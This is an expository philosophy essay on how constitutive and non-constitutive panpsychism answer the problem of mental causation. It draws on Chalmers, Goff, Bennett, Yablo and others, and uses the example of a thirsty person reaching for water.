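# Constitutive and Non-Constitutive Panpsychism and the Problem of Mental Causation

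## Two forms of panpsychism and the problem of mental causation

Panpsychism is the view that some fundamental physical things have conscious experience. Few of its current defenders think that everything has a mind, although the name comes from the Greek words for "everything" and "mind". In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) counts the view as true if, for example, all photons are conscious, even if rocks and numbers are not. A thing is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that thing, however simple the experience. Consciousness of this kind doesn't require thought, which hardly anyone now attributes to photons.

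Spinoza and Leibniz held versions of panpsychism, and it had many adherents in the nineteenth century. After decades of neglect, analytic philosophers took it up again in the late twentieth century, largely because they were dissatisfied with the two main alternatives. Physicalists, who hold that everything is fundamentally physical, had not produced a satisfying account of consciousness. Dualists, who hold that mind and matter are both fundamental, had trouble explaining how minds move bodies.

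Panpsychists disagree about how the experience of people and animals relates to that of more basic things. Constitutive panpsychists think that human experience consists in more basic experience, while non-constitutive panpsychists think that it is something in addition to it. The disagreement matters a good deal for mental causation, the influence of minds on bodies.

If a thirsty person is asked why she reached for a glass of water, she will answer that she was thirsty, meaning that she had a particular unpleasant feeling. A physiologist can explain the same movement differently. Cells in her brain respond to the concentration of her blood, signals pass from neuron to neuron, and nerves make her arm muscles contract. This explanation does not mention the feeling, yet it seems complete. How, then, does the feeling help cause the movement, if it does at all?

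The felt quality of thirst is a phenomenal property, which means that it characterises what it is like to be a subject. The puzzle is whether this property helps cause a thirsty person to reach for a drink, and not merely whether some event in her head moved her arm. An event can have an effect in virtue of some of its properties and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The glass breaks because of the note's acoustic properties, not because of any meaning it may carry. If the feel of thirst likewise contributes nothing to the reaching, the thirsty person is wrong about why she reached. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, quotes Jerry Fodor, who thought that if it is not literally true that "my wanting is causally responsible for my reaching", then nearly everything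 he believed was false and it was the end of the world.

### Grounding and the two forms

Chalmers calls the experience that panpsychists attribute to fundamental physical entities microexperience, and the experience of humans, animals and other non-fundamental things macroexperience. Feeling thirsty, for example, is a macroexperience. Nobody can say much about microexperience, but Chalmers expects it to be very simple. An experience of redness is much simpler than a stream of conscious thought, and he expects a quark's experience to be much simpler still.

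Philosophers describe how the two are related in terms of grounding, the non-causal relation in which one fact holds wholly in virtue of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, by Philip Goff, William Seager and Sean Allen-Hermanson, illustrates grounding with a party. There is a party at Bill's house because Bill and his friends are dancing and drinking there. The party just consists in people dancing, drinking and so on. Their revelry does not cause the party in the way that wizards might cause a spirit to appear by a magical dance, since the spirit would be an additional thing in the room. Grounding also has greater modal strength than causation, because the wizards' dance might have conjured nothing under other laws of magic, whereas the same revelry would be a party under any laws of nature.

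Chalmers defines constitutive panpsychism as the thesis that microexperience wholly or partially grounds macroexperience. On this view, a person's thirst is at least partly grounded in the tiny experiences in her brain. The word "partially" allows the brain's structure or functional organisation to be among the grounds as well. Non-constitutive panpsychism is the thesis that both kinds of experience exist but microexperience does not ground macroexperience. Mørch compares the constitutive picture to a wall and its bricks, and the usual non-constitutive picture to smoke and the fire that produces it.

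Goff amends these definitions. In his version, constitutive panpsychists hold that facts about human and animal consciousness are grounded in more fundamental kinds of consciousness, while non-constitutive panpsychists hold that such facts are themselves fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Panpsychism* explain the change. Some panpsychists are cosmopsychists, who think that the universe as a whole is conscious, and some of these hold that human minds are aspects of this one cosmic experience. Chalmers's definition excludes them from constitutive panpsychism because they do not ground human experience at the micro level. Yet they share its central claim that human experience is nothing over and above something more basic. Chalmers does stipulate that his "microphysical" entities need not be small, so his definition could perhaps be stretched to cover the universe,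 but Goff's wording includes these cosmopsychists without that stretch.

"Fundamental" in Goff's definition means ungrounded, not uncaused, so a non-constitutive panpsychist can say that the experiences of particles in the brain produce the thirst, and even that the thirst would vanish without them. Chalmers describes two ways this dependence might work. Laws of nature might link certain microexperiences to the macroexperiences they give rise to. Or laws might connect physical properties with experience separately at each level, particles with microexperience and brains with macroexperience, without any constitutive link between the two sorts of experience.

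### Weak and strong emergence

Most non-constitutive panpsychists are emergent panpsychists, who think that macroexperience strongly emerges from what is more basic. The word "strongly" is needed because scientists and philosophers use "emergence" for two quite different things.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern its parts. His example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state step by step according to simple rules about their neighbours. In some automata, patterns called gliders form and travel across the grid. Someone who had read only the rules might well not foresee the gliders, but they follow from the rules and the starting arrangement, and anyone could deduce them with enough calculation. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, rightly calls this kind of emergence "innocent",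 since the gliders add no law or ingredient to the grid.

Chalmers's paper defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could not, it seems, deduce what it is like to see red. Yet a duplicate of a person's brain would presumably have the same experiences. If physics does not entail this connection, there must be basic laws beyond those of physics that link physical states with conscious ones. C. D. Broad, a British emergentist of the early twentieth century, had already posited such "trans-ordinal" laws between levels of nature.

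Chalmers's example concerns emergence from the physical. Emergent panpsychists start from a base that already contains experience, and for their view deducibility is a poor test of strong emergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on panpsychism, many of them believe that someone who understood the nature of microexperience could predict what macroexperience it would produce. Macroexperience would then fail Chalmers's test for strong emergence, although these emergentists regard it as a fundamental addition to the world. The dispute about panpsychism needs a metaphysical criterion instead: a feature of a whole is strongly emergent when the parts produce it but do not ground it, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

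Calling a feature emergent does not settle what it does, and to say that it has causal powers is to make an additional claim. Chalmers points out that a new quality could emerge without influencing the level below, or that new behaviour could emerge in complex systems without any new quality. The strong emergentists surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* usually claim both new qualities and new powers that the parts lack. These powers include downward causation, in which a whole changes what its parts do. An emergent thirst with such a power could alter the firing of neurons.

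### Dispositions and quiddities

A second distinction among panpsychists concerns the place of microexperience in physics. It starts from the observation that physics describes properties by what their bearers tend to do. Things with mass resist acceleration and attract one another, and negative charges attract positive charges and repel other negative ones. Properties defined this way are called dispositional. Bertrand Russell pointed out in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes the relational structure of matter but not its intrinsic nature. In Chalmers's terms, physicists specify the mass role but not the property that plays it.

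A quiddity is the categorical property that underlies a fundamental physical disposition. A categorical property characterises how a thing is, not merely what it would do in a given situation. Mørch compares the relation between dispositions and quiddities to that between software and hardware. A program is a pattern of logical relations, and it can run only on a machine whose own nature is not just more software.

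Some philosophers of physics think that the world consists entirely of structure or dispositions, with no quiddities. Russell found this absurd, complaining that all things would then merely be "each others' washing". Chalmers grants that the purely dispositional view is respectable, and claims only that the idea of a world with quiddities is coherent and that there is not much evidence against it.

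Russellian panpsychists hold that some quiddities are phenomenal properties. For example, what plays the mass role might be a kind of experience or, since mass comes in amounts, an experiential quantity. The view is attractive because one hypothesis would explain both where experience fits into nature and what underlies the dispositions that physicists describe. It also makes the word "physical" ambiguous. Narrowly physical properties are the roles that physics describes, while broadly physical properties also include the quiddities that fill those roles. For a Russellian panpsychist, an electron's experience is therefore broadly but not narrowly physical.

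### Four combinations

Whether macroexperience consists in more basic experience is independent of whether basic experience underlies physical dispositions, so there are four possible positions on the person's thirst. The two questions are easy to conflate because the answer to both is yes on the best-known panpsychist view, and because philosophers standardly take Russellian views to be constitutive.

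| | Russellian | Non-Russellian |
|---|---|---|
| **Constitutive** | Her thirst consists in basic experiences, and these play roles such as those of mass and charge. | Her thirst consists in basic experiences, but these play no physical role. |
| **Non-constitutive** | Basic experiences play physical roles, and her thirst is something further. | Basic experiences play no physical role, and her thirst is something further. |

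Constitutive panpsychism alone does not explain how a person's thirst could move her arm. Suppose that her thirst consists in the experiences of particles, but that these microexperiences are separate from mass, charge and other physical properties. Then, as Chalmers remarks, it is hard to see how the microexperiences could be causally relevant to anything physical, and the thirst would have no causal power to inherit from them. Russellian panpsychism alone does not secure mental causation either. It makes the microexperiences causally active by having them play the roles of mass and charge, but if the thirst is something over and above them, it needs a causal role of its own. Only constitutive Russellian panpsychism connects the thirst to the arm's movement through ordinary physics, and it does so only if the thirst consists in microexperiences and those microexperiences play the physical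 roles.

### The exclusion argument against dualism

Panpsychists hope to escape a problem that dates back at least to 1643, when Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body, since moving a body seemed to require contact and a soul cannot touch anything. Most philosophers have since stopped believing in souls. Many dualists today are property dualists, who hold that a person is a wholly physical thing whose brain has phenomenal properties in addition to its physical ones. But according to *Recent Work on Mental Causation*, a survey of the literature, they face a similar problem, because they have to explain how mental properties, instead of mental substances, could affect the physical world.

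The standard form of the difficulty is the exclusion argument, which one can put as five claims that cannot all be true:

1. **Efficacy.** Felt thirst causes the person's arm to move.
2. **Distinctness.** Felt thirst is not identical with any physical state, and no physical state grounds it.
3. **Causal closure.** Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. **Exclusion.** An effect with one sufficient cause has no second, independent sufficient cause, unless the two overdetermine it.
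5. **No systematic overdetermination.** Physical effects do not regularly have two independent causes, each sufficient on its own.

The movement of her arm is a physical event with a cause, so closure implies that it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably some state of her brain. Distinctness implies that her thirst is neither that state nor anything that consists in it. Exclusion then implies that the thirst is not a further sufficient cause of the movement, unless the movement is overdetermined. We should not accept overdetermination here, because people reach for water when thirsty all the time, so it would be systematic. Therefore, the thirst does not cause the movement, contrary to the first claim.

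The thirst cannot be a partial cause that works together with the brain state, in the way that a lightning strike and a drought can start a forest fire when neither would have done so alone. If the brain state is sufficient by itself, the thirst has nothing to contribute, and if it is not, closure is false.

Closure implies only that physical events never need non-physical causes. It allows such causes, and it also allows events with no cause at all, as some quantum events may be. The argument therefore requires exclusion as well. That principle has to be limited to "independent" causes, because when one billiard ball knocks another into a pocket, so do the particles that make up the first ball, and nobody thinks the ball and the particles compete. Chalmers therefore considers an exclusion principle too strong if it makes a thing compete with its own grounds. Genuine overdetermination requires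 something like two bullets, fired separately, that strike a victim at the same moment, each sufficient to kill. Such cases happen, but it seems incredible that they should happen every time anyone does anything. Mørch puts the worry in terms of laws. The laws that lead from conscious states to behaviour would have to mirror exactly the laws that lead from brain states to behaviour, though they could have diverged in countless ways.

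List and Stoljar, in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, dispute that the argument works against dualism. They argue that it uses "distinct" in different senses. Dualists think that in some possible world the thirst or the brain state could occur without the other. They need not think this is possible under the actual laws of nature, and usually deny it. Perhaps, then, a sound exclusion principle applies only to causes that could occur separately under the actual laws, in which case the dualist can count both the thirst and the brain state as sufficient. In one of their examples, a lecturer loses a job because the university refuses tenure, and the tenure committee always consists of the most successful professors. The university's decision and the professors' judgment both caused the lecturer to lose the job, although under other by-laws they could have differed.

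The university example helps the dualist less than it seems to. A university decides through its committees, so its decision on this occasion seems to consist in the professors' vote. Dualists deny that thirst consists in brain states in this way. Lawful correlation is a weaker relation than grounding, and a defender of the argument can fairly ask why it should be enough to stop two causes from competing. List and Stoljar also reply only to arguments that mental states *cannot* be causes if brain states are. They leave open the more modest objection that, once the brain state suffices, there is no reason to suppose that a distinct mental state causes anything.

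Those who accept that the five claims conflict have to reject one of them, and the main positions on mental causation differ over which one to reject.

Epiphenomenalists reject efficacy. They hold that brain states produce the thirst but that the thirst has no physical effects, so the person would be mistaken about why she reached for the glass. They also have to explain why she says "I'm thirsty" when she is thirsty, if the feeling plays no part in producing the words.

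Interactionists accept efficacy but reject closure. They hold that non-physical experience changes physical events, so between the dry mouth and the outstretched arm, something happens in the brain that physical causes alone would not have produced. Chalmers describes this view as a large bet on the future of physics, and many philosophers think that findings in the brain sciences already count against it.

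Physicalists reject distinctness. If the thirst is a brain state, or consists in one, then there is no separate cause to exclude, just as there is none with the billiard ball and its particles. But physicalists must then make sense of how a feeling could be nothing over and above physical processes. It seems possible to conceive of a creature physically identical to the thirsty person that reaches for an identical glass but feels nothing. Many people are dualists because they think such a creature, which philosophers call a zombie, really is possible.

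That leaves overdetermination, which few have been willing to embrace, though Eugene Mills defended it as the dualist's most plausible option in 1996.

Like the physicalist, a constitutive Russellian panpsychist can reject distinctness, provided "physical" means broadly physical, because the thirst consists in quiddities that already have effects in the brain. A non-constitutive panpsychist cannot give this answer, since on that view nothing more basic grounds the thirst. Chalmers concludes that the non-constitutive panpsychist must therefore choose, as the dualist must, between epiphenomenalism, interactionism and overdetermination.

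## The constitutive view: human experience inherits its causal powers

Constitutive Russellian panpsychists hold that a person's thirst moves her arm through the microexperiences that constitute it. Chalmers explains this in two steps. Microexperiences are causally relevant to physical events because they play the roles that physicists describe, and macroexperiences inherit this relevance because microexperiences ground them. In *Does Panpsychism Explain Mental Causation?*, Baysan (2024) calls these steps the basing claim and the inheritance claim, and doubts that they succeed.

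### From particles to thirst

For Chalmers, a property is causally relevant to an event if a correct causal explanation of the event mentions instances of that property. High temperatures in Victoria, Australia, for example, were causally relevant to the bushfires there. According to the basing claim, microexperiences are causally relevant to physical events in this sense. Electrons repel one another because they are negatively charged, and physicists know charge only as whatever makes things behave that way. If a simple kind of experience makes them behave that way, then electrons repel one another because they have that experience. The experience is responsible for a force already in physicists' equations and doesn't add a new one, so the laws of physics stay the same.

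In the thirsty person's brain, neurons fire when charged particles cross their membranes. Something has to play the charge role there, as it does everywhere else, and for the Russellian panpsychist it may well be experience. Experience would then have a causal role at every stage between the change in her blood and the contraction of her muscles, even though physiologists describe those stages without mentioning it.

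None of this yet gives her thirst a causal role. The electrons in the glass have the same charge as the electrons in her brain, and presumably the same microexperience, but that microexperience is not thirst. Baysan writes that the basing claim "might be very good news for photons and quarks", but it does not obviously give human experience a causal role.

The inheritance claim is meant to explain how a human experience can cause behavior through the microexperiences that constitute it. Suppose a thirsty woman reaches for a drink, and her thirst consists in a vast number of microexperiences arranged in a certain way in her brain. Together these microexperiences send signals along her nerves and contract her muscles. The movement of her arm consists in the movements of its particles. So her thirst moves her arm because the microexperiences that make up the thirst cause the particle movements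 that make up the reaching. No single microexperience is a thirst or could lift an arm, but the same microexperiences must together do both. If those that make up her thirst had no influence on her arm, the thirst might inherit some causal powers from them, but not the power to make her reach.

Chalmers supports the inheritance claim with the example of a billiard ball, which inherits its causal relevance from its particles. The ball adds no push to those of its particles, yet it is still a cause. Neurons are related to their particles in the same way, so anyone who denies that wholes can inherit causal relevance must also deny that neurons make muscles contract. The physiologist's explanation of the reaching then fails along with the thirsty person's own. This seems to me the best reason to accept the claim, although some philosophers question whether wholes inherit causal powers even in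 ordinary physical cases.

The comparison also shows the general appeal of constitutive panpsychism. Roelofs, in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, observes that once the right particles are in the right pattern, with the right forces and laws, the existence of hands, chairs or planets needs no further explanation. Constitutive panpsychists want to say the same about minds. They treat consciousness, like mass and charge, as a widespread ingredient of nature, and a human being as one complicated arrangement of it.

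### Why the causes do not compete

If both the thirst and the microexperiences are sufficient for the movement, the movement may seem to have two causes when one would be enough. Chalmers replies that this is at worst "benign overdetermination", unlike two bullets striking a victim at once. He cites Stephen Yablo and Karen Bennett, who explain in different ways why closely related causes do not compete.

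Yablo's best-known example concerns a pigeon, which in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* has been trained to peck at crimson patches. A patch's being crimson is enough to make the pigeon peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red made no difference. Crimson is a specific way of being red, or in philosophers' terms a determinate of the determinable red. Yablo thinks brain states are related to mental states in a similar way. He adds that the less specific property is sometimes the better candidate for the cause, because a cause should be proportional to its effect and include no more than the effect required. If the thirsty person would have reached for the glass even if a few particles in her brain had been different, her thirst is better proportioned to the reaching than the exact state of her particles is.

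But Yablo's explanation does not fit constitutive panpsychism perfectly. He warns against thinking of brain states as prior to mental states, because he thinks mental states would then have no causal role. Constitutive panpsychists, however, think microexperiences are prior to the thirst, because they ground it. A person's thirst is also not obviously a less specific version of what her particles feel, in the way that red is a less specific version of crimson.

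Bennett's explanation suits them better. In *Exclusion Again* (2007), Bennett proposes a test for overdetermination. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if the effect would still have occurred had either cause occurred without the other. Each of the two bullets would have killed the victim alone, so that case passes. A lightning strike and a drought that start a fire together do not pass, because neither would have started it alone. For the thirst and the microexperiences, the test requires both of these conditionals to be true:

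- If the thirst had occurred without those microexperiences, her arm would still have moved.
- If those microexperiences had occurred without the thirst, her arm would still have moved.

The test also requires that neither conditional be true merely because its "if" clause describes something impossible. On the constitutive view, the second conditional fails this requirement because the microexperiences, arranged as they are, ground the thirst and so could not have occurred without it. A smaller group of microexperiences, such as those in a few neurons, could occur without any thirst, but they would do so in circumstances like a laboratory dish, where they would not move an arm, so the conditional would be false. In both cases, the thirst and the microexperiences do not overdetermine the movement.

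Bennett devised the test to defend physicalists who distinguish mental properties from physical ones, but it works for anyone who thinks that the lower-level cause necessitates the higher-level one. It does not work for dualists, who think that only a contingent law connects brain states with thirst. They can make sense of a situation in which the law fails just once and the brain state occurs without the thirst. Nothing physical would be different, so if closure is true, her arm would still move. This gives a principled answer to List and Stoljar's suggestion that lawfully connected causes need not compete, because a lawful connection, unlike grounding, leaves the second conditional true.

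Bennett has shown that dualists cannot deny overdetermination by arguing that their two causes fail the test, as physicalists and constitutive panpsychists can. But because passing the test is necessary and not sufficient for overdetermination, she has not shown that the dualist's two causes overdetermine the movement.

The test also does not show that the thirst causes anything. Bennett makes this point in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy* (2024), which compares her approach with Jessica Wilson's. According to Wilson, a weakly emergent feature has some of the causal powers of its base and no others. If two people pay a bridge toll with a single banknote from a shared piggy bank, they have paid only once. Similarly, a mental state and its base would share one set of powers. Wilson's approach would make "inheritance" almost literal, since the thirst would have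 some of the microexperiences' own powers. It would also explain why the thirst has any powers at all. In Bennett's test, we assume that the thirst is a cause and show only that this assumption does not lead to overdetermination. A reply to the exclusion argument has to do no more than that, but the positive case for the thirst's causal role has to come from the basing claim and the comparison with other wholes.

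### The Hegelian argument

Chalmers also favours this view because of what he calls the Hegelian argument, which moves from a thesis and an antithesis to a synthesis. The thesis is materialism and the antithesis is dualism. There is a powerful argument against each, and Chalmers looks for a synthesis that withstands both.

The argument against materialism is the zombie argument. Let P be all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q some truth about consciousness, such as "I am conscious".

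1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.

Something is conceivable in this sense if one cannot rule it out by reasoning alone. The third premise rests on the idea that grounding requires necessity. If all the physical truths could hold without consciousness, consciousness is something beyond them. Materialists can deny that zombies are conceivable, but Chalmers thinks they must then define consciousness by what it does, which most philosophers find implausible. They can also say that zombies are conceivable but impossible, though this seems to require a brute necessity found nowhere else.

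The argument against dualism is Chalmers's version of the exclusion argument, which he calls the causal argument.

1. Some physical events happen partly because of phenomenal properties.
2. Physical causes fully explain every physical event that has a cause.
3. If they do, then physical properties ground every property that helps to cause physical events.

It follows that physical properties ground phenomenal properties, and so that materialism is true. The third premise functions as the exclusion principle but exempts wholes and their grounds.

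The two arguments have contradictory conclusions, but in both, "physical" can cover only the roles that physicists describe (the narrow sense) or the quiddities too (the broad sense). Narrow physicalists think that narrowly physical truths ground all the truths about consciousness, while broad physicalists think that broadly physical truths do. Constitutive Russellian panpsychists are broad physicalists but not narrow ones. Chalmers thinks that whether this makes them "really" physicalists is mostly a question about words.

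A structural zombie lacks experience but has the same narrowly physical properties as a conscious person, while a categorical zombie has the same quiddities as well. When people imagine a zombie reaching for a glass of water, they imagine particles with the same arrangement and behaviour as a thirsty person's. They do not deliberately copy the quiddities, because nobody knows what the quiddities are. So the exercise gives us reason to think that structural zombies are possible, but little reason to think that categorical zombies are. Constitutive Russellian panpsychists can accept structural zombies. In such a creature, something other than experience plays the charge role and moves its arm. This does not show that the thirsty person's experience is idle, just as the existence of electric cars does not show that petrol engines are idle. However, Robert Howell objects, as Alter and Coleman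 report in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism* (2018), that experience might play the role without doing so because of how it feels.

The causal argument also has a narrow and a broad version. The broad version starts from the closure of the broadly physical, the claim that every caused physical event can be fully explained in terms of roles and the quiddities that play them. Constitutive Russellian panpsychists accept both this premise and the conclusion that broadly physical properties ground the thirst, which is already their view.

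Constitutive Russellian panpsychists reject the conclusion of the narrow version, and Chalmers mainly suggests that they deny its second premise, that the narrowly physical is causally closed. Suppose someone explains why an ion moved by saying that it had some property that makes ions move in such conditions. This may be true, but it doesn't identify the property that made the ion move. On the Russellian view, every explanation in only narrowly physical terms is incomplete in this way.

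Interactionists also deny closure, but much more radically. As Alter and Coleman explain, they posit gaps in the sequence of events that the physical sciences describe, and fill the gaps with mental events. Russellians posit no such gaps, so a neuroscientist who traced every event from the dry mouth to the outstretched arm would find that each followed from earlier ones by the known laws. In terms of Mørch's comparison with software, no step of the program is missing, although the program still needs a machine to run on.

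Chalmers mentions in a footnote that panpsychists could instead grant that narrowly physical explanations are complete and reject the third premise. That premise rests on the idea that once there is a full physical explanation, any other explanation must either derive from it or compete with it. This overlooks the possibility that the physical explanation has deeper grounds. If microexperiences underlie the roles that physicists describe, then an explanation in terms of microexperiences underlies the explanation in terms of roles. Because the two explanations are not independent, they do not compete.

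A panpsychist might go further and say that there is only one property. Alter and Coleman describe a version on which negative charge is the property that underlies it, together with a law about how things with that property behave. Which reply is best depends partly on what words like "charge" refer to. If "charge" refers to whatever plays the charge role, then charge may itself be a kind of experience. If it refers to the property of having something that plays the role, then experience realises charge but is not identical with it. Chalmers considers many such differences verbal. On any of these replies, the physical and experiential explanations of the reaching are not rivals.

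On Chalmers's reading, the zombie argument refutes narrow physicalism and the causal argument supports broad physicalism. These conclusions are compatible, and constitutive Russellian panpsychists accept both.

### Powers from the cosmos

Constitutive cosmopsychists regard human minds as aspects of a conscious universe, and they think the thirst inherits its powers from that universe rather than from micro-level experiences. Goff defends this view in *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation*, building on Jonathan Schaffer's claim that facts about the universe as a whole ground the facts about its parts.

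Goff calls the relevant relation grounding by subsumption. Someone reading in a café has a single experience that includes the look of the page and the sound of the cups. Goff finds it more natural to regard these smaller experiences as aspects of the whole than to regard the whole as a bundle of them. He thinks that regions of space are likewise aspects of space, and that a ball's redness is an aspect of the red ball.

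If the thirst is an aspect of the universe, it need not compete with the universe as a cause, just as a fire's heat does not compete with the fire to warm a room. The universe's nature underlies all the behaviour that physicists describe, including what happens in one person's brain and arm, and her thirst belongs to that nature. The universe could not have been exactly as it is without the thirst, so Bennett's test gives the same result as before.

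Goff prefers this to the bottom-up view because he thinks the latter makes human minds less than fully real. A party exists only in the sense that we use the word "party" to report that people are revelling. If human experience were related to microexperience in this way, human minds would be "mere shadows cast by the structure of our discourse". A thirst that existed only in this lightweight sense would presumably cause things only in a lightweight sense too. An aspect of a real thing, by contrast, can be as real as the thing itself. Goff assumes that all grounding works in one of these two ways, but he acknowledges that someone might find a third. It seems worth looking for one, since most people think that a billiard ball is real and depends on its particles.

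Goff also doubts that consciousness, as we know it from our own case, is enough to explain causal powers. Epiphenomenalism seems coherent, which suggests that the nature of a feeling does not by itself include a power to act. He therefore proposes that consciousness is one aspect of a richer property, "consciousness+", whose other aspects are hidden from us, perhaps permanently. On his version of the view, the thirst has effects because it belongs to a property that includes more than how the thirst feels.

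Cosmopsychists don't need to build human minds out of smaller ones, but they must explain how one cosmic mind could contain many limited ones. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, calls this the decomposition problem and thinks it is just as hard. Goff concedes that we can't imagine one subject being an aspect of another, but replies that we can't imagine four-dimensional objects either, and we still take them to be coherent.

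### Quiddities and the combination problem

The constitutive account of mental causation requires that quiddities exist, since experience cannot play the charge role if nothing does. Chalmers's modest defence of quiddities falls well short of showing that they exist.

Even if there are properties that play the physical roles, they may not be experiences. Panprotopsychists hold that fundamental things have properties that are not experiences but that together constitute experience. If these properties play the physical roles, panprotopsychists can answer the zombie and causal arguments in the same way as panpsychists do. As Chalmers recognises, the Hegelian argument therefore supports the disjunction of panpsychism and panprotopsychism, which he calls Russellian monism.

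The account also needs a solution to the combination problem. William James, who raised the problem in 1890, imagined twelve men who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Chalmers turns this into another zombie argument. It seems conceivable that there could be a "panpsychist zombie", whose particles have the same microexperiences as those in a person's body, in the same arrangement, but without any further subject who is thirsty.

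Panpsychist zombies are a serious threat to the account of mental causation. If microexperiences are the quiddities, then a panpsychist zombie is a categorical zombie, which Chalmers said we had little reason to think conceivable. If such zombies are possible, microexperiences do not ground the thirst, and the thirst cannot inherit their causal relevance. The microexperiences could also occur without the thirst and the arm would still move, which would make Bennett's second conditional true and leave the constitutive panpsychist in the same position as the dualist.

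The Russellian part of the view, which gives microexperience its causal role, makes other aspects of the combination problem harder. There are only a few fundamental physical properties, so there can be only a few kinds of microexperience to play their roles. Yet people experience an enormous variety of colours, sounds, smells and tastes. A panpsychist who did not require microexperiences to play physical roles could posit as many kinds as necessary. Russellians also expect microexperience to have the structure that physicists find in matter, so one would expect combined microexperiences to be structured like a brain, but a visual field seems to have quite a different structure. Chalmers considers this mismatch one of the more powerful objections to constitutive Russellian views.

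Panpsychists can't simply reply that experience is not what it seems because, as Roelofs points out, physicalists could then say the same, which would weaken the case against physicalism. Roelofs defends a middle position, on which introspection reveals enough about experience to refute physicalism but not enough to reveal the microexperiences.

No proposed solution to the combination problem has won wide support, and Chalmers does not claim to have solved it. He is about equally confident in Russellian monism and substance dualism, the view that subjects of experience are fundamental non-physical things. Substance dualists hardly face a combination problem, but they face the problem of mental causation.

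## The charge that non-constitutive panpsychism repeats dualism's difficulties

Emergent panpsychists avoid the combination problem because they deny that a person's thirst consists in the experiences of her particles. Those who think that only contingent laws of nature link microexperiences with thirst can accept that panpsychist zombies are possible, such as a creature with all of a thirsty person's microexperiences but no thirst. If this zombie would still reach for a glass of water, it is hard to see what thirst contributes to anyone's reaching. If it would not, then thirst makes particles move in ways they would not otherwise have moved.

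Chalmers raises this problem for non-constitutive panpsychism in general. Even if microexperience has a causal role, he argues, macroexperience will lie outside the broadly physical network. Applied to the thirsty person, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing broadly physical grounds her thirst.
2. If nothing broadly physical grounds her thirst, then it lies outside the network of fundamental physical roles and the quiddities that play them.
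3. Either this network contains a sufficient cause of her arm's movement or it does not.
4. If it does, her thirst either does not cause the movement or is a second, independent sufficient cause of it.
5. If it does not, her thirst can cause the movement only by changing what would otherwise have happened in the network.
6. Therefore, her thirst is idle, overdetermines the movement, or interferes with physics.

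Non-constitutive panpsychists are committed to the first premise, and the fourth is the exclusion principle. The second is easier to dispute. A property can be ungrounded and still belong to the network if it plays a fundamental physical role itself. Someone might therefore propose that a whole brain has fundamental physical properties of its own and that thirst is the quiddity of one of them.

In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff takes up a suggestion of this kind from Mørch. He distinguishes physical closure from micro-level closure, the stronger claim that every event has a sufficient cause that is at the micro-level or wholly grounded there. If thirst is an ungrounded physical state of the brain, it can move an arm without violating physical closure. But the same three options arise at the micro-level. If the particles suffice for the movement, the thirst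 is idle or redundant. If they don't, the thirst changes what they do. The proposal may matter a great deal for the evidence, but it doesn't remove this choice.

### Why active particles do not help

A Russellian who is also an emergent panpsychist thinks experience moves matter all the time. This may seem an advantage over dualism. If a charged particle's experience can push another particle away, why couldn't a person's thirst move her arm?

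But these are different experiences. The one that plays the charge role helps make her neurons fire. Her thirst does not play that role, and on the emergentist's view it does not consist in anything that does. Mørch compares microexperience to a fire and macroexperience to the smoke it produces, which does not boil a kettle even if the fire does.

A person's experience doesn't inherit a particle's causal powers merely because both are experiences. Things don't acquire causal powers just by resembling other things that have them. If they did, one person's thirst could inherit the power to move her arm from somebody else's thirst. The constitutive panpsychist's inheritance claim is plausible because it concerns a whole and what that whole consists in. As Chalmers points out, a macroexperience grounded in neither microphysics nor microexperience cannot inherit causal relevance from either.

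The difficulty does not depend on emergence. Chalmers considers "autonomous" panpsychists, some of whom hold that microexperience and macroexperience are both fundamental and that neither depends on the other. They face the same problem, because the causal relevance of one kind of experience again appears to exclude that of the other.

Some panpsychists concede much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on panpsychism, which Goff co-wrote, say that emergentist Russellian monists try to explain what causes human consciousness, whereas most Russellian monists try to explain what grounds it. According to the notes, this difference makes it unclear whether emergentists can reconcile mental causation with the causal closure of the physical world. This is not a problem for an emergentist who rejects closure, but it does mean that emergentists cannot simply adopt the usual Russellian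 account of mental causation.

### What each outcome costs

Suppose first that the thirst has no effects. Then the person would have reached for the glass, drunk, and said "I was thirsty" even if the thirst had never arisen. In the slides for a talk, *Panpsychism, Emergence, and Russellian Monism*, Chalmers describes this kind of view as having "one-way" laws, which lead from the physical to experience but not back. Besides raising the problem of people's reports, he points out that the view may be incompatible with people knowing they are conscious. It also seems to make the match between what people feel and what they say a coincidence.

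Epiphenomenalists can say that it is only an intuition that a person's thirst makes her reach for a drink, but they must also deny that she can know about her thirst only if it affects what she believes. An emergent panpsychist who is a Russellian can add that her particles' experience did move her arm, but this is little consolation to someone who, like Fodor, wants *his* wanting to be responsible for his reaching. The view also oddly implies that every electron's experience has effects and that the only experiences without effects are those of people and animals, which are the only ones for which anyone has direct evidence.

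If the thirst interferes with physics, a channel in a neuron's membrane might open when the surrounding particles alone would have left it closed or made it less likely to open. The laws then run from thirst to brain as well as from brain to thirst. The person is right that she reached because she was thirsty, but the laws that govern particles elsewhere don't fully govern the particles in her head. Chalmers thinks that most physicists would reject this, although he mentions that experience might act in the collapse of the quantum wave function.

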